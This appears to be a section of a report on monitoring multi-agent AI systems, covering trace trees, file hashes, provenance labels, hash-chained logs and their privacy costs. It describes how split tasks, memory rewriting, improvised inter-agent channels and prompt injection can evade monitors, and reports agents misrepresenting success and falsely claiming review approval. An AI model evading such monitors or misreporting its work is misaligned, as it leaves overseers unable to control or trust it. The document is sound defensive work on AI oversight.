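An outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment in October didn't test the company's monitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

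Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, analyzes conversations from many accounts together. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. Analysts normally see these descriptions, and Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

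Clio groups conversations by similarity, so it could miss the invoice theft for the same reason as the clustering monitor. Its minimum group size protects individuals' privacy, but it would also hide a plan that uses only two accounts.

| Check | What it judges | What it sees of the rest of the job | Several accounts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | One request, with a compact session transcript | Not stated | None described |
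| Claude Code's classifier | One action, with user messages and tool calls | The user's request at delegation, the worker's actions at return | None described |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors | Reasoning, actions and sequences of activity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clio | Groups of summarized conversations | Only conversations with similar summaries | Yes |

### From a request to a tree

Engineers had to connect scattered records long before they built AI agents. One click on a website can set off calls to dozens of services, and somebody looking for the slow one needs to know which records belong to that click. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records, and its conventions for AI agents include standard names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. Linking works as follows:

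1. When the user's request arrives, the scaffold gives it a trace identifier, a long random number that is almost certainly unique.
2. Each operation gets a record of its own, called a span. A span can cover a single tool call or a worker's whole run.
3. When the orchestrator starts a worker, the scaffold passes on the trace identifier and the identifier of the span that started the worker. The worker's span stores both.
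4. The software that collects the spans puts those with the same trace identifier together and connects each one to its parent.

In the invoice theft, all the spans have the same trace identifier and form this tree:

| Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The orchestrator handles the repair request |
| 2 | 1 | Worker A runs |
| 3 | 2 | Worker A reads the customer table |
| 4 | 2 | Worker A writes a file |
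| 5 | 1 | Worker B runs |
| 6 | 5 | Worker B uploads a file |

A monitor can now tell that one job both read customer data and sent something out. It can't tell that the two are connected, because the parent column records which operation started another, but not where the data came from. The scaffold could also store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, whenever an agent writes or uploads a file. Spans 4 and 6 would then have the same hash. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so if worker B compresses the file first, the scaffold also has to record that the compressed file came from the original.

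OpenAI already exports Codex's user prompts, approval decisions and network activity as OpenTelemetry logs, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*.

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, needed such an export because of its isolation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the security software on customers' computers couldn't see what the agent was doing. Administrators can now retrieve event logs through OpenTelemetry's transfer protocol, but only after the fact, so they may learn of a theft too late to stop it.

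### Where the tree breaks

A trace normally covers one request. If a user asks an agent to collect data into a file on Monday and to send the file on Thursday, the system records two traces with different identifiers, and neither has a gap that suggests the other exists. A monitor that keeps file hashes can link the traces by looking for the hash of Monday's file in Thursday's records, provided Monday's records still exist.

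Memory is harder to follow because models rewrite it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a failure called authority collapse. A note such as "a customer claims that refunds need no approval" might become "refunds need no approval" when a model rewrites the agent's memory. In the work they cite, memories lost limits on their use this way in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

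A long session can lose information in the same way. When a context fills up, many scaffolds replace its older parts with a summary. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average, while extracting the constraints separately and keeping them fixed preserved most of them. The orchestrator in the invoice job could therefore lose the warning about the tax module even without delegating anything.

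When activity crosses to another account, the link between contexts can be lost altogether. In one incident, a hostile file got Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through an address that Cowork needs to function. To Anthropic's servers, the request looked like any other customer's. Because "only the VM knows provenance", as Anthropic put it, the company added a filter inside the virtual machine (VM) that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token.

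Another provider may discard the trace identifier, start a new trace or decline to share its records. Investigators then have to compare evidence by hand, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July.

The tree also can't show a channel that the scaffold's designers don't know about. In the OpenAI incident, each of the about 1,200 agents would have produced a separate tree, in which a message to another agent would have looked like a request to a package repository.

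### What agent logs leave out

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies and compares logging tools on ten criteria. Three cover where a tool records: whole runs, single calls to models or tools, and communication between agents. Five cover what it records: the state of the agents involved, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The other two distinguish tools built into the scaffold from tools that intercept traffic at its edges.

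Wang and colleagues define communication to include messages between agents and handoffs of tasks, but not local tool calls. That definition is sensible for classifying software, but it would exclude a channel that agents improvise out of tool calls. They also conclude that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence, and that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing. For example, two scaffolds might both record "approved" when one means that a person clicked a button and the other means that a classifier flagged nothing.

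Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. Without timestamps, a reader can still follow the order of steps within one transcript, but can't tell from two separate transcripts whether worker A read a table before worker B sent a file.

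Agents' own descriptions can't reliably fill these gaps. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A log that recorded such a claim as an approval would be more misleading than a log with no approval field.

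### Recording what crosses a boundary

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the scaffold record every transfer of information between four places: the agent's current context, the stored history of its session, its long-term memory, and the outside environment. Transfers include handing a task to a worker, reading a file, summarizing a context, and saving a memory.

Each record identifies the input and output, with a hash of each and labels for how far to trust it and how sensitive it is. The record also gives the time, the component that acted, the person or account responsible, any approval, and the results of any checks. The scaffold's code writes the record, so it doesn't rely on the model's account of its own actions.

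To make tampering visible, each record also contains the hash of the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *H* is the function that computes the hash. If somebody changes record 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in record 4. But somebody who controls the whole log can change record 3 and recompute every later hash. The design therefore also needs signatures, or at least a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write. By default, Codex keeps its Auto-review transcripts on the user's own machine, where an agent that escapes its sandbox might reach them.

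A hash chain shows that nobody altered the records, but not that the scaffold recorded everything. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels and floods of events as open problems, and they exclude compromised scaffolds and operators who can rewrite the store from their scope. Their design might have preserved good evidence of what each agent in the OpenAI incident requested, but it wouldn't by itself have identified the repository as a message board.

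The researchers tested an implementation on 240 multi-step runs with deliberately inserted faults. It traced faults to their causes and caught violations that ordinary logs of tool calls missed, and the checks that didn't use a model took microseconds. Because the researchers chose the faults, the results show that the records help with known kinds of failure, but not what fraction of plans designed to evade the records would be caught.

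### Keeping workers apart and their records together

These parts can be combined without widening any worker's context. Suppose the scaffold labels the customer table "private". When worker A reads the table and then writes a file, the file gets the same label, and so does worker B's context once B reads the file. The log goes to a server that neither worker can reach. When worker B tries to upload the file, an ordinary rule holds the upload because the label is private and the destination is outside. A monitor reads the text of both sessions only after the upload is held, then decides whether it is theft or legitimate accounting work.

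The label rule has to come first because a monitor that opens the joined view only when a session looks suspicious will never open it if each session looks innocent. With labels, the monitor can decide when to open the joined view without relying on how the briefs are worded.

The rule also limits how much text the monitor reads. The earlier example had 100,000 sessions in 5,000 jobs of twenty workers each. If the rule holds an action in 2% of those jobs, the monitor opens only 2,000 sessions. The 2% is an assumption, and it could be far too low in an accounting department, where sending private data out is routine.

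Labels can spread too widely, much as a causal graph can become over-connected. If a scaffold summarizes forty trusted messages and one untrusted web page together, a cautious rule marks the entire summary as untrusted. After a few such steps, nearly everything has the most restrictive label and the rule holds nearly every action. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Recording too little lineage, however, can let leaks through. In a shared-memory system they cite, the software blocked the leaks researchers had measured only when it recorded 75–90% of the lineage.

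The monitor's responses can also leak information between contexts. Auto-review sends the agent a written reason for each refusal, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. But if a joined monitor gave the reason "this file contains the card details that worker A collected", worker B would learn something that isolation had kept from it. A fixed refusal code would avoid this, though the agent would probably find an acceptable solution less often.

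Researchers have tested several of these parts separately. CaMeL and similar systems enforce source labels within one agent's work, the 240 runs tested transfer records, and simulations of the clustering monitor showed that a first check using little compute can determine when a model should read further. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole arrangement of isolated workers, labels that follow data between them, and a monitor that opens the workers' records only when a rule fires. The arrangement's recall, false positive rate and effect on ordinary work are therefore unknown.

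### The costs of a joined record

Isolation spreads a job's secrets over several contexts, but a log that joins those contexts collects the secrets in one place. An intruder who gets into the log can read what every worker read, possibly for months of jobs. One defense is to keep the labels and hashes in one store and the text in another, which is encrypted and has tighter access. An intruder could still recover a nine-digit customer number from its hash, because there are only a billion possible values and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia propose keyed hashes for identifiers, which can't be matched this way without a secret key.

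Keeping a secret out of every context is safer still. Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the host computer and never passes them into the virtual machine, so code running there can't reveal them. This works for passwords, which an agent can use without reading, but not for payment details when the agent's job is to read them.

Monitors also read hostile text, and one that reads the workers' joined contexts is exposed to the hostile text from all of them, so an injection in one file could influence the verdict on the whole job. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where someone could mislead Auto-review into approving a command.

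People investigating an attack can also spread it. After an internal exercise at Anthropic, staff shared a working hostile prompt in Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Anthropic protects its classifier by withholding tool results from it and having a separate probe scan them. But a joined monitor without access to tool results would often miss the evidence that connects two workers. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model reads the text only to fill in set fields, such as the type of data and its destination, and ordinary code makes the decision. An attacker can still try to get a false value into a field, just as they can with the forms that isolated workers return.

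Privacy rules limit which records a monitor may join. When Anthropic compared serious harm in auto mode and manual sessions, it used only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use. This limit is reasonable, but it makes plans that use several accounts much harder to see. If half of all accounts opt in, and each account's choice is independent, records from every account in a plan are available 25% of the time for two accounts and about 3% of the time for five. People who intend harm may also be less likely to opt in.

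Retention rules can break the link between a memory and the transcript it came from. Shah and Kathrotia argue that if part of a session ends up in long-term memory, the scaffold has to keep that part of the transcript for as long as the memory lasts. Claude Code deletes workers' transcripts after 30 days by default, so a memory from January that misleads an agent in March would point to a transcript that no longer exists. The scaffold could delete the memory along with the transcript, but the agent would then forget useful things. It could instead keep the transcript, but that would leave more data for an intruder to find.

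Keyed hashes are less useful for linking records between companies. Two providers with different keys can't tell that they handled the same file, because their hashes of it don't match. If they share a key, each can test guesses about the other's customers. A company that runs all its own workers under one scaffold avoids this problem, so it can build most of a joined record now. Two competing providers that each serve half of a plan would first have to agree on what to reveal to each other.
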